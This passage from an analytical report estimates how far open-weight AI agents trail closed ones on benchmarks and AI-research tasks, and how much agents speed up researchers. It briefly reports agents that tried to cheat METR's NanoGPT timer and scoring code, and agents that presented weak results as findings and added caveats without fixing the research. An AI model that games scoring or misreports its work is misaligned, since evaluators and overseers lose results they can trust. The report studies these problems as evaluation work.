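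V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by much less on SWE-bench Verified than on PortBench, more likely because SWE-bench Verified no longer separates strong models from very strong ones than because DeepSeek trained for the public test. GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, shows the same pattern (last column), trailing GPT-5.5 by 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 37 on PortBench. V4 Pro is about level with GPT-5.4 mini on both. If DeepSeek had gained much from training on public tests, V4 Pro should have clearly beaten GPT-5.4 mini on SWE-bench Verified but not on PortBench. However, OpenAI could have trained for SWE-bench Verified as well.

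The single score also combines fields in which V4 Pro performs very differently. V4 Pro got 97% on one mathematics test, where GPT-5.5 got 100%, but 46% on the abstract-reasoning test, where GPT-5.5 got 79%. CAISI weights the five fields equally, so software engineering makes up a fifth of the score. An estimate for a laboratory that wants coding agents should give software engineering much more weight. CAISI does not publish a lag for each field, so V4 Pro might be more or less than eight months behind on the two software tests alone.

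### Why the numbers disagree

V4 Pro trails by about two months on one estimate and eight on another, largely because different organizations picked the tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. Opus 4.6 scored 999 on those tests, nearly 200 points above V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task were about three times higher. This difference could arise even if all of DeepSeek's reported numbers were true, because a developer can leave out the tests on which its model does badly.

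Developers can also improve their scores on tests they did not choose. Test questions may leak into the training data, or developers may deliberately build practice environments that resemble the benchmark and train the model on them. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes a market for such environments, in which the leading American laboratories pay very high prices for new ones and their followers, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount. Lambert expects Chinese laboratories to keep up wherever someone can build an environment that mirrors the test. He also assumes that they focus slightly more on benchmarks than American laboratories do, although he calls their models strong.

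Testers have moved towards private tests. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the share of its Intelligence Index that rests on private tests to 40%, to make the index harder for laboratories to game. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 and said that private datasets made up the majority of the index for the first time. The share is 60%, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026).

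The new version widened the gap between the best closed and the best open model from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. Moonshot had not yet published K3.1 Pro's weights that day, so the best model anyone could download trailed Opus 5.5 by 26 points, with a score of 32. A week later Moonshot published the weights, and the best downloadable score rose to 46.

Private tests don't explain all of the wider gap. Artificial Analysis also replaced tests with harder ones and gave agent tasks more weight. One of the largest differences between open and closed models was on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions that Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists as not private. K3.1 Pro got 37% and Opus 5.5 got 68%. So at least some of the gap comes from difficulty, as with CAISI's software tests. Points in version 5 also aren't equivalent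 to points in version 4.

Human or machine judges can also bias a result. Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, judge AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that makes up 15% of the index. Artificial Analysis uses a panel to reduce bias towards any one family of models, but none of the three is open-weight.

K3.1 Pro did lead one part of the new index, Terminal-Bench 4.0, with a score of 67%. In this benchmark, an agent completes 66 tasks by typing commands into a computer, and its score depends on whether its work passes automatic checks. Because this is close to a coding agent's usual work, the result is a strong argument against applying the 12-point gap directly to programming.

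The other coding test, FrontierCode 2.0, gives a partly similar result. It uses 132 changes to real open-source projects, which are graded by automatic tests and a rubric. Any change that fails a check the rubric treats as essential gets zero. Opus 5.5 came first, but DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash got 28%, ahead of two closed models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon (25.7%) and GPT-6 Luna (25.2%). K3.1 Pro got 25.5%. On coding, then, the best open models beat several closed ones but trail the very best.

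How much computing the tester allows also matters. Anthropic's models have an effort setting that controls how long they work on a problem. Between the lowest and highest settings, Opus 5.5's score on the new index rises by 23 points and its cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. If 58 is its score at the highest setting, subtracting 23 gives about 35 at the lowest, 11 points below K3.1 Pro. A recipient with a small budget might do better with the open model, even with access to the best closed agent.

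CAISI capped tokens, weighted by type, at one million per task on PortBench and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified. It says its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of this cap, its instructions to the model and its simple harness. Artificial Analysis lets reasoning models use as many tokens as their developers allow. Neither choice is wrong, but a cap will lower the score of a model that needs many tokens to reach the right answer.

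Tom's Hardware points out that the four-month figure compares models running on online services, so a recipient that can only run models small enough for one server would be more than four months behind.

Open-weight models can lead in one kind of work and trail in another. When Kimi K3 came out in July, it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding (building web pages), according to Axios. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3 had failed to produce the most serious kind of software attack on any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models had done so on about 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so a paying customer would not get the same performance. UK AISI had earlier put open models four to seven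 months behind on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

AI research differs from web design and hacking, so tests made of AI-research tasks are better evidence about it than any general index. A reasonable first estimate of the general lag in December 2026 is three to eight months. The low value is Raschka's count for 3 December, which is measured on a public scale. The high value is CAISI's, which is seven months old and concerns a weaker model than K3.1 Pro. Around four to six months is a sensible middle estimate because it allows for the daily growth of the lag and for the tendency of open models to do worse on tests their makers haven't seen.

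Benchmark scores may understate how far open-weight models trail. K3 scores higher than Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, yet they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to the better software around Fable and largely to the difference between benchmarks and real work. Lambert notices something similar when he uses open models as agents, because he has to clear their context more often than with Claude Code or Codex.

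### From months to task length

A lag in months is hard to connect to research, because nobody knows offhand what four months of progress is worth. Time horizons help here. If the length of task that closed models can complete doubles at a steady rate, then the lag converts into a ratio:

ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

In Mozilla's fit, closed models' time horizons double every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag is 0.8 of a doubling, or a factor of about 1.74 (2^0.8). Mozilla puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, so by this arithmetic an open model 4.4 months behind it would have a horizon of about 7 hours. With the four-month doubling time that Anthropic reports, the factor would be about 2.1 (2^1.1) and the open model's horizon would be between 5 and 6 hours.

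The table applies the formula to four of the lags above. All the ratios are arithmetic.

| Lag | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days (K3.1 Pro at release) | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 93 days (K3.1 Pro on 3 December) | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 4.4 months (Mozilla) | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 8 months (CAISI on V4 Pro) | 2.7 | 4.0 |

The lag must be calculated with the doubling time of closed models, because it measures how long ago they were at the level open models have reached now. Mozilla also estimates that the horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months (by calculation). This is safer to read as a sign that the growth rates are uncertain. Anthropic's figure of a four-month doubling time for AI in general would remove nearly all of the difference between the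 two rates.

The lag in months can also fall because progress speeds up, even if the ratio between closed and open agents' capabilities stays the same. If the length of tasks that agents can handle doubles every 5.5 months, a lag of 4.4 months means that closed agents handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones do. If it doubles every four months, a lag of only 3.2 months gives the same ratio.

The ratio of two agents' time horizons doesn't measure their relative effect on productivity. A 12-hour horizon at 50% means that the agent fails half of 12-hour tasks, and its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. Mozilla's summary of its estimate, "under eight hours either model does the job; past twelve, neither does", therefore makes the cutoffs sound sharper than they are. On a 7-hour task, the open agent in the example would succeed about half the time and the closed one somewhat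 more often. A researcher with the open agent could split the work into shorter pieces, run the agent twice or fix its mistakes, all of which would take much less time than doing the job by hand. On one-hour tasks, the two agents might hardly differ.

### Models the public has not seen

All of these estimates compare models available outside the laboratories. Epoch warns that its estimate may understate the true gap, because the leading closed companies don't always release their best models. Researchers at those companies also get new models before the public does. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the company began selling Fable 5.

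If Anthropic's researchers still work with models about 114 days ahead of the public ones, then on 3 December they were 207 days, or almost seven months, ahead of a laboratory using K3.1 Pro. Assuming the length of task that agents can handle doubles every four months, their agents would handle tasks more than three times as long as K3.1 Pro could, compared with 1.7 times for the closed agents on public sale. This comparison treats the open side as having no unreleased models, which is about right for a middle power that depends on downloads but wrong for Moonshot or Alibaba, whose staff also get new models early.

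Marginal uplift depends on the public gap, because a recipient with access to the products on general sale gains the difference between those products and its fallback. The internal gap is the relevant one for the provider's lead, which depends on what its own researchers use. A provider that sells its public agents but keeps its newest models to itself gives up only part of its advantage, and the part it keeps could be as large as the part it gives up.

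## Testing open and closed agents on AI-research work

A provider cannot tell from a lag of four to six months how much research the recipient would lose to a refusal. Measuring that requires giving open and closed agents the same research work and comparing the results. Several teams gave AI-research work to closed agents in 2026, but few also ran strong open-weight models, and those that did sometimes gave one side a better harness.

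### Why coding scores can mislead

An older coding test can hide a large gap between models, as SWE-bench Verified did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In a comparison by MindStudio, a software vendor, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and its successor GLM-5.3 score fairly close together on Terminal-Bench 2.1, at 81.0 and 88.2. On the harder version 3.0, they score 4.6 and 28.3, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 21.1.

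Most coding tests also tell the agent what to build, while a researcher has to decide how to get an answer. *NIBench* (2026) gives some idea of how much this matters. Each model tried its 56 brain-imaging analysis tasks twice, once with a protocol for the analysis and once without. With the protocol, the best closed model scored 0.994 and the best open-weight model 0.845. Without it, the best scores were 0.949 and 0.658, so the gap nearly doubled. On average, removing the protocol lowered closed models' scores by 0.09 and open-weight models' scores by 0.38.

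The best open-weight models in that comparison were two versions of Qwen 3.5, with 122 billion and 27 billion parameters. Both are much smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the figures probably exaggerate what a well-equipped recipient would lose. But AI researchers often have to choose the method themselves, and a test that supplies the method will tend to make the weaker model look better than it would in practice.

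A useful test of AI research therefore needs:

- a target that anyone can check, such as a training time to reduce or a published result to replicate;
- a fixed budget that covers both the model's tokens and the computing for its experiments;
- a human baseline, meaning what skilled people achieve on the same problem for a known amount of time or money;
- tasks whose solutions the model did not see in training.

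*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many of the existing tests. The table shows five of them, plus PaperBench.

| Test | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce published computational studies from their code and data |
| PaperBench | Replicate AI research papers |
| MLE-Bench | Compete in 75 contests from the data-science site Kaggle |
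| RE-Bench | Solve seven research-engineering problems that human experts also tried under time limits |
| MLS-Bench | Improve the methods in machine-learning systems and algorithms |
| PostTrainBench | Train small language models to do better on a chosen test |

According to METR, most tests of this kind either lack a human baseline or have one only for people who worked for 8 or 40 hours. The time limit can change whether agents or people do better. On both RE-Bench and PaperBench, agents beat people when the limit was short and fell behind when it was long.

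### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that avoids picking a single budget. An agent's expenditure horizon is the amount of money at which the agent and a human make equal progress on a problem. Below that amount the agent is the better buy, and above it the human is. To measure it:

1. Choose a problem with one measurable goal, and a starting point that people have already improved a great deal.
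2. Estimate how much progress a dollar of skilled human labour buys, and plot it as a line.
3. Let the agent work on the problem, count everything it spends on tokens and experiments, and plot its best result so far against that spending.
4. Rerun the agent's solutions to weed out lucky results.
5. Find the point at which the agent's curve drops below the human line.

If people need c dollars to make a 1% improvement, and G(x) is the percentage improvement an agent has made after spending x dollars, the expenditure horizon is the x at which:

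G(x) = x ÷ c

The curves cross because agents collect the easy improvements quickly and then stall, while people keep finding more. METR compares this to apple-picking, with agents able to reach only the lower branches. Running an agent twice does not double the gain because the second run goes after the same easy improvements that the first already found. If agents stop stalling, the curves will not cross and the measure will no longer work.

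METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, the model-training contest. It interviewed two contributors who together held 25 of the contest's 82 records. They recalled spending about 142 hours on six of these records, which cut training time by a combined 9.8%. That is about 14 hours of work per 1% reduction. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from the code, then scaled the estimates up because they were much lower than what the contributors remembered. Its final estimate was about 16 hours per 1%, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour, and METR rounded this to $2,500.

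The true human cost is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out the work behind published ideas that contributors borrowed, as well as general thinking time, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over a year. The human line also counts only labour, while the agents' spending includes chips. This favours the humans only slightly, because the contributors had each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records.

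### What the agents achieved on NanoGPT

METR tested six models, which started from a training-time record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each agent could use 32 data-centre chips and spend up to about $10,000 over five days. In most runs, 70% to 90% of the money went to experiments. Agents in earlier trials had tried to cheat, so METR kept the timer and scoring code in files the agents could not edit.

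The agents logged larger gains than they had made, because training time varies from run to run and an agent that tries hundreds of variants will record some lucky ones. When METR reran each claimed improvement more than 40 times, the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The other four models had made real improvements, with expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 cut training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour works out to a 4% cut, so both agents did much worse than people over the full budget.

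Some of these gains were also of limited use. The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes for METR and would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds data to the chips, which the agent had found by timing each step of training. Most of the other changes were "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would be less useful for training other models.

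Kirgis and colleagues list a large automated search that the company Prime Intellect ran on the same contest. Prime Intellect reports that its agents beat a human baseline. Both results can be true, since an agent can beat a baseline more easily when it can spend much more than the people who set it.

The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human progress. METR recalculated the horizon at costs of $1,000 and $10,000 per 1% gain. In the table, the gain at each crossing is calculated by dividing the horizon by the cost of a 1% gain.

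| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

METR argues that the gain at the crossing should be fairly stable even if the estimate of human cost is wrong. That is true for estimates between $2,500 and $10,000, because both agents have nearly stalled by the crossing. At $1,000, people overtake the agents almost immediately and the ranking of the two models reverses. It would be better to compare what open and closed agents achieve for the same money, because that requires no estimate of human cost.

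### What the runs imply for open models

METR discusses five of its six models by name, all of them closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It discusses no open-weight model, so what follows is inference.

On CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5. If the two were also equal on NanoGPT, V4 Pro would have found no improvements beyond noise, while GPT-5.5, released at about the same time, made real gains. In that case, an agent that could not optimise training code on its own was only about eight months behind one that could. A modest lag can therefore matter a lot on tasks where an agent is no help until it reaches a certain level of ability. But CAISI's result averages five fields, and nobody has shown that V4 Pro and GPT-5 are equal on this kind of work.

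The threshold for making progress on NanoGPT is probably below GPT-5.5's level. GPT-5.2, which came out about four months after GPT-5, kept finding improvements as it spent more. GLM-5.2 has since passed GPT-5.2 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests of agents, and Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro are stronger still. The best open-weight agents of late 2026 can therefore probably make some real progress on NanoGPT, and a recipient that lost access to closed agents would probably still get gains, but smaller ones. Closed models have also improved since July, and METR's runs do not cover GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2.

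### Open and closed agents on PostTrainBench

Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tests how well agents can do this without help. The agent gets a small base model, one test to improve its score on, a single H100 chip, internet access and ten hours. It has to find its own training data and write its own code, and it may not train on the test questions or substitute another model. A language model checks for cheating, and a run that breaks the rules gets the base model's score.

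There are four base models and seven tests, covering mathematics, science, programming, tool use, writing and health. The overall score gives each test a weight in proportion to:

1 ÷ (score of the official assistant version − score of the base model)

The overall score gives the most weight to tests on which the official version improves least. The base models score 7.5 overall, and the official assistant versions, which teams of experts built with far more computing power, score 51.1.

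In March, Rank and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 23.2. The best open-weight model, GLM-5, scored 13.9, and Kimi K2.5 scored 10.3. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper by researchers at Alibaba and several Chinese institutions, has newer results from the same benchmark. It also tests specialised harnesses, shown in the last two rows of the table.

| Model | Type | Harness | Score |
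|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Codex | 36.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | Claude Code | 32.9 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | Claude Code | 32.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | Claude Code | 31.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | Codex | 27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | Codex | 19.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | *TrainExplorer* | 39.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | AutoTrainess | 26.9 |

In general-purpose harnesses, the best open-weight agent achieved 41% of the best closed agent's improvement over the base models in March and 85% in the newer results (our calculation). Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.5, released about three months earlier, and scored within a point of Opus 4.8.

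One test, function calling, accounts for all of the remaining 4.3-point gap between K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It requires a model to write a correct request to a software tool. The models Sol trained averaged 94.4% and those K3 trained averaged 9.7%, a difference worth about 6.3 points of the overall score. On the other six tests together, K3 is about 2 points ahead, calculated from the benchmark's weights. K3's function-calling score is close to the base models' 1.5%, so most of its runs either failed or broke a rule. Scores on this test also vary widely between runs. In March, GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8 on it, with a standard deviation of 50.8. K3 and Sol are too close on this benchmark to say which is better at post-training.

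Harnesses matter at least as much as models in these tests. Rank and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 in OpenAI's Codex but 7.7 in the open-source OpenCode, close to the score for doing nothing. Gemini 3 Pro also did worse in OpenCode, though Claude Opus 4.5 did equally well in both. In March, the leading open-weight models ran only in OpenCode, so some of the gap between open and closed models at that time may have come from the harness.

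The newer results have the opposite bias. The *TrainExplorer* harness draws on a library of more than 300 papers on training methods and changes one part of the training procedure at a time. It raised GLM-5.2 from 31.7 to 39.0, well above Sol in Codex, but the paper does not include a run of Sol in the same harness. AutoTrainess, another specialised harness, raised the closed GPT-5.4 by about 8 points. If Sol gained as much, it would score about 44, and closed agents would be ahead again.

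This makes the fallback more promising for a recipient, because its engineers can build a better harness without anyone's permission. How far the result carries over to frontier research is uncertain. The base models have at most 4 billion parameters and fit on one chip, while training a frontier model requires coordinating thousands of chips and can fail in far more ways.

### Research questions without a score

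All of these tests give the agent a number to improve. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without giving them one. They used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. They gave each paper's central question to an agent and asked the original authors, who had spent months on the question, to grade the result as conference reviewers.

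The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with any company's models. It had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, credits for chips, and access to the web. It did all the engineering without human help. The authors gave its papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' ideas were often close to those of the original authors, but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up on their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and left more than half of the model budget unspent. They also asked AI reviewers for feedback. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but the agents added caveats to their papers instead of changing the research.

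Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all of the same failures, so the harness is unlikely to explain them. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The study included no open-weight models.

Even so, the result matters for deciding whether to refuse access to closed agents. A recipient loses nothing when a provider withholds an agent that cannot do the job. If neither kind of agent can complete an open-ended project, the marginal uplift from closed agents has to come from the engineering inside projects that people direct, where the best open-weight agents are close. This could change quickly. *NIBench* suggests that open-weight models fall further behind when they have to choose the method themselves, so closed agents may well be the first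 to do open-ended research competently. A recipient without access to them would then, for a while, lack a capability that no harness could add to an open-weight model.

### Tests that laboratories run on themselves

AI companies can test agents on their own unpublished research, which is more realistic than any public benchmark, but they have less reason to compare their agents fairly with a rival's. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the model's 81-page system card (the safety and capability report published with a release) doesn't mention this. To show what a recipient would lose, OpenAI would also need to say how much time an open-weight agent would have saved.

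A survey in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview also lacks a comparison with open-weight models. METR reports that 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its harness.

Moonshot's internal comparison of K3.1 Pro with Claude and GPT models is closer to the evidence needed for an estimate. But Moonshot chose the tasks and which results to publish, and outsiders cannot rerun the tests. If Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro trails Claude on some kind of work, that deserves more weight than a claim that it leads, because the admission goes against the company's interest.

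### How to run a fair comparison

The table gives a procedure for comparing an open agent with a closed one. For each step, it lists the error caused by skipping it and which agent that error usually favors.

| Step | What happens without it | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Run both models in one shared harness, then run each in the best harness available for it | One model works with tools designed for another | Usually closed models; open ones if only they get a specialised harness |
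| Use private tasks, or start from a point later than the models' training data | A model can repeat solutions it has already seen | The model with newer training data, or whose maker practised on the test |
| Let the agent choose its method | The instructions do part of the research | Open models |
| Record results at several budgets | A tight limit cuts off models that work in many small steps | Models that finish in fewer steps |
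| Repeat every run, and re-score the winning solutions | Luck looks like skill | Whichever model made more attempts |
| Report the cost of tokens and experiments | A small advantage at a very high price looks like a bargain | Closed models |
| Test the version of the open model that the recipient would run | A compressed or badly hosted copy stands in for the real one, or the reverse | Closed models if the copy is worse than the recipient's; open models if it is better |

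Some tests already follow parts of this procedure. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on building other AI agents, runs seven models, including Kimi K3, in one neutral harness with the same limits on time and turns. It also runs Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, but lists no run of K3 in Moonshot's own Kimi Code, so only the closed models could benefit from the extra runs.

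Private tasks matter for closed models too. METR first started its NanoGPT agents from a November 2024 speedrun record. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned applying "known speedrun improvements", and both it and Opus 4.8 could name specific later records when asked. METR discarded those runs and restarted from the March 2026 record, after checking that no model knew of anything later.

*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) shows that a tight message limit can lower an agent's score. CTI-REALM tests agents on writing rules that detect cyberattacks, which is not AI research, but the same problem could arise in any agent test. It allows 70 messages per task, and an agent that runs out scores zero even on the stages it has already passed. DeepSeek V4 Flash ran out on 12 of 50 tasks under this limit and on none with a limit of 250.

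With enough turns, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 0.74 at $2 a run, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 at $50. The savings are much smaller in AI research, where experiments cost much more than tokens. In METR's runs, tokens made up roughly 10% to 30% of the cost, so even a free model would have saved less than a third.

How the tester hosts the open model also matters. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compares GLM-5.2 on a company's own machines with Anthropic's models in the cloud. GLM-5.2 scored only 7 points below Opus 4.8 on the public test SWE-bench Pro (62.1% against 69.2%), but the gap in defect rates was much larger in actual use. The company had compressed GLM-5.2 to save memory and adapted its harness, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap came from the model. A recipient short of chips might have to compress its model too, and then the compressed version is the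 right one to test.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons, and the procedure is a good template for other tests. METR chooses and adjusts a harness for each model on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Software and human reviewers check for cheating. For open models, METR also has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and doesn't keep the private tasks. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model. The last open-weight model in METR's list of updates through May 2026 is Kimi K2 Thinking, which it added in November 2025.

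Rank and colleagues put the chips for one full pass through PostTrainBench at up to about $840. Model charges added $600 to $750 for Claude Opus 4.6 and about $170 for GLM-5. At those prices, a small comparison of one closed and one open model, with three passes in each of two harnesses, would cost about $15,000. The same design on NanoGPT would cost $120,000, at $10,000 a run. Neither comparison would cover models that laboratories keep to themselves, unless the laboratories gave the testers access.

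## Measuring how much faster researchers work with agents

Tests of an agent working alone leave out the researcher, who picks the problem, notices when the agent has gone wrong and spends time checking its work. Estimating researcher uplift requires comparing what people get done with the agent to what they would have got done without it. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 consists of two randomised trials on programmers, usage records from OpenAI, several staff polls and one outside review of Anthropic.

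### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, developers list the tasks they plan to do, a random draw decides whether they may use AI on each one, and they record how long each task takes. Because the draw is random, the tasks in each group should be about equally hard on average, so a consistent difference in time should come from the AI. Developers have to describe each task before the draw so that they can't steer the awkward ones into whichever group they like.

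The result is a percentage change in time, which converts into uplift for that kind of work:

uplift = 1 ÷ (1 + change in time)

If tasks take 20% less time with AI, the uplift is 1 / 0.8, or 1.25.

METR (2026) describes two such trials. In one, run between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI. Kwa recalls that they believed AI had made them about 20% faster, and he puts this partly down to inexperience with the tools. Agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown is a poor guide to their effect on developers' speed now. The developers' mistaken belief still matters because many later figures come from asking people how much faster they feel.

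METR started the second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The developers had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code projects.

| Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
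| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both follow-up intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference. METR doesn't trust the central estimates either.

### Developers who won't work without AI

By late 2025, many developers did not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay, and some refused to join METR's trial. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

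In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time on five of them, so the true saving is 25%. The developer withholds three of those five from the study to be sure of using AI on them. METR then sees only the other seven tasks and measures a saving of 14%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more people. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to manual work. Others couldn't say how long a task had taken because they had worked on something else while the agent ran. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low, but calls the data very weak evidence about the size of the true gain.

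Agents have made the trial even harder to repeat on AI researchers. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, so the time spent on any one task is hard to define.

### Speed, code and value

Surveys avoid these problems, but they again rely on people's beliefs about their speedup, which can be wrong. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR thinks value is closer to what most survey designers want to know. It gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard much faster than they could by hand, though the dashboard isn't important to the project and barely advances the research.

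Estimates from code have the same weakness. Epoch AI looked at 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. Three AI models read each of their changes and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to write it without AI. Epoch then added up each contributor's hours for each day. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of those days contained more than 24 hours of work by this measure, compared with 2% a year earlier.

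Epoch treats the estimates as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built things differently. The AI judges also disagreed, and on the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest.

AI-written code can also be longer for the same job. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without access to AI, and Kwa reports that they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. A laboratory that counts lines or merged changes would treat part of that extra length as progress. Kwa also mentions that the count can include code people would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool for drawing a project's task list.

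### OpenAI's records of its own researchers

Unlike outside testers, OpenAI can see what its researchers ask agents to do. For its September 2026 account, OpenAI used an AI classifier to sort past tasks into successes and failures, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. In November, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded on their own in 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

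The average combines very different success rates across tasks. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agents succeed 72% of the time when answering technical questions. The rate is 29% when they build environments in which to train and test models.

OpenAI warns that the rise may partly come from researchers changing what they delegate. In a simplified case with only two kinds of task, monitoring training runs (79% success) and writing code to serve finished models (25%), increasing the share of monitoring tasks from a quarter to half would raise the average success rate from 38.5% to 52%, even if the agents had not improved.

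A success rate is not a speed-up, but a simple model links the two. Suppose that briefing an agent and checking its work takes a tenth of the time the researcher would need to do the task, and that the researcher does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. Then:

uplift = 1 ÷ (0.1 + 1 − success rate)

At the March rate of 23%, uplift on two-to-four-hour tasks is 1 / 0.87, or 1.15. At the October rate of 46%, it is 1 / 0.64, or 1.56. The model is crude because researchers can do other work while they wait and can rescue a failing agent partway through. By September, OpenAI had found that more than half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one intervention.

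Use of agents has grown much faster than their success rate. At the list prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and about $2,400 in October. The heaviest tenth each used about $23,000 or more a day in October. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* gives the recent growth rate in its title. OpenAI's researchers don't pay these bills, so they have little reason to stop when another hour of agent time is worth less than its price. An outside laboratory would have to pay, and at $2,400 a day for 250 days a year, the median level of use would cost $600,000 per researcher (arithmetic).

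OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments, and the number per active experimenter reached a record high in August. OpenAI points out that its computing power has also grown a lot since 2025, so agents can't be the only cause of the increase. TechRadar notes that these measures of activity do not establish that the science is going faster.

The kind of help agents give matters as well as the amount. Researchers credited people with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, and said that models had helped carry out those ideas. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some staff who train the initial model said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. A refusal would set a recipient back more if open-weight agents could not give this kind of help.

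### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

For the November report, OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their access to frontier coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power.

These answers imply a figure for uplift. If a team of 60 people with agents is worth as much as 100 without them, each person with agents must produce 1.67 times as much (100 / 60). The answer about computing power needs Greenblatt's exponents, 0.55 for researchers and 0.45 for computing. Under these, a team that would give up 30% of its computing power must be getting an uplift of about 1.34 in return:

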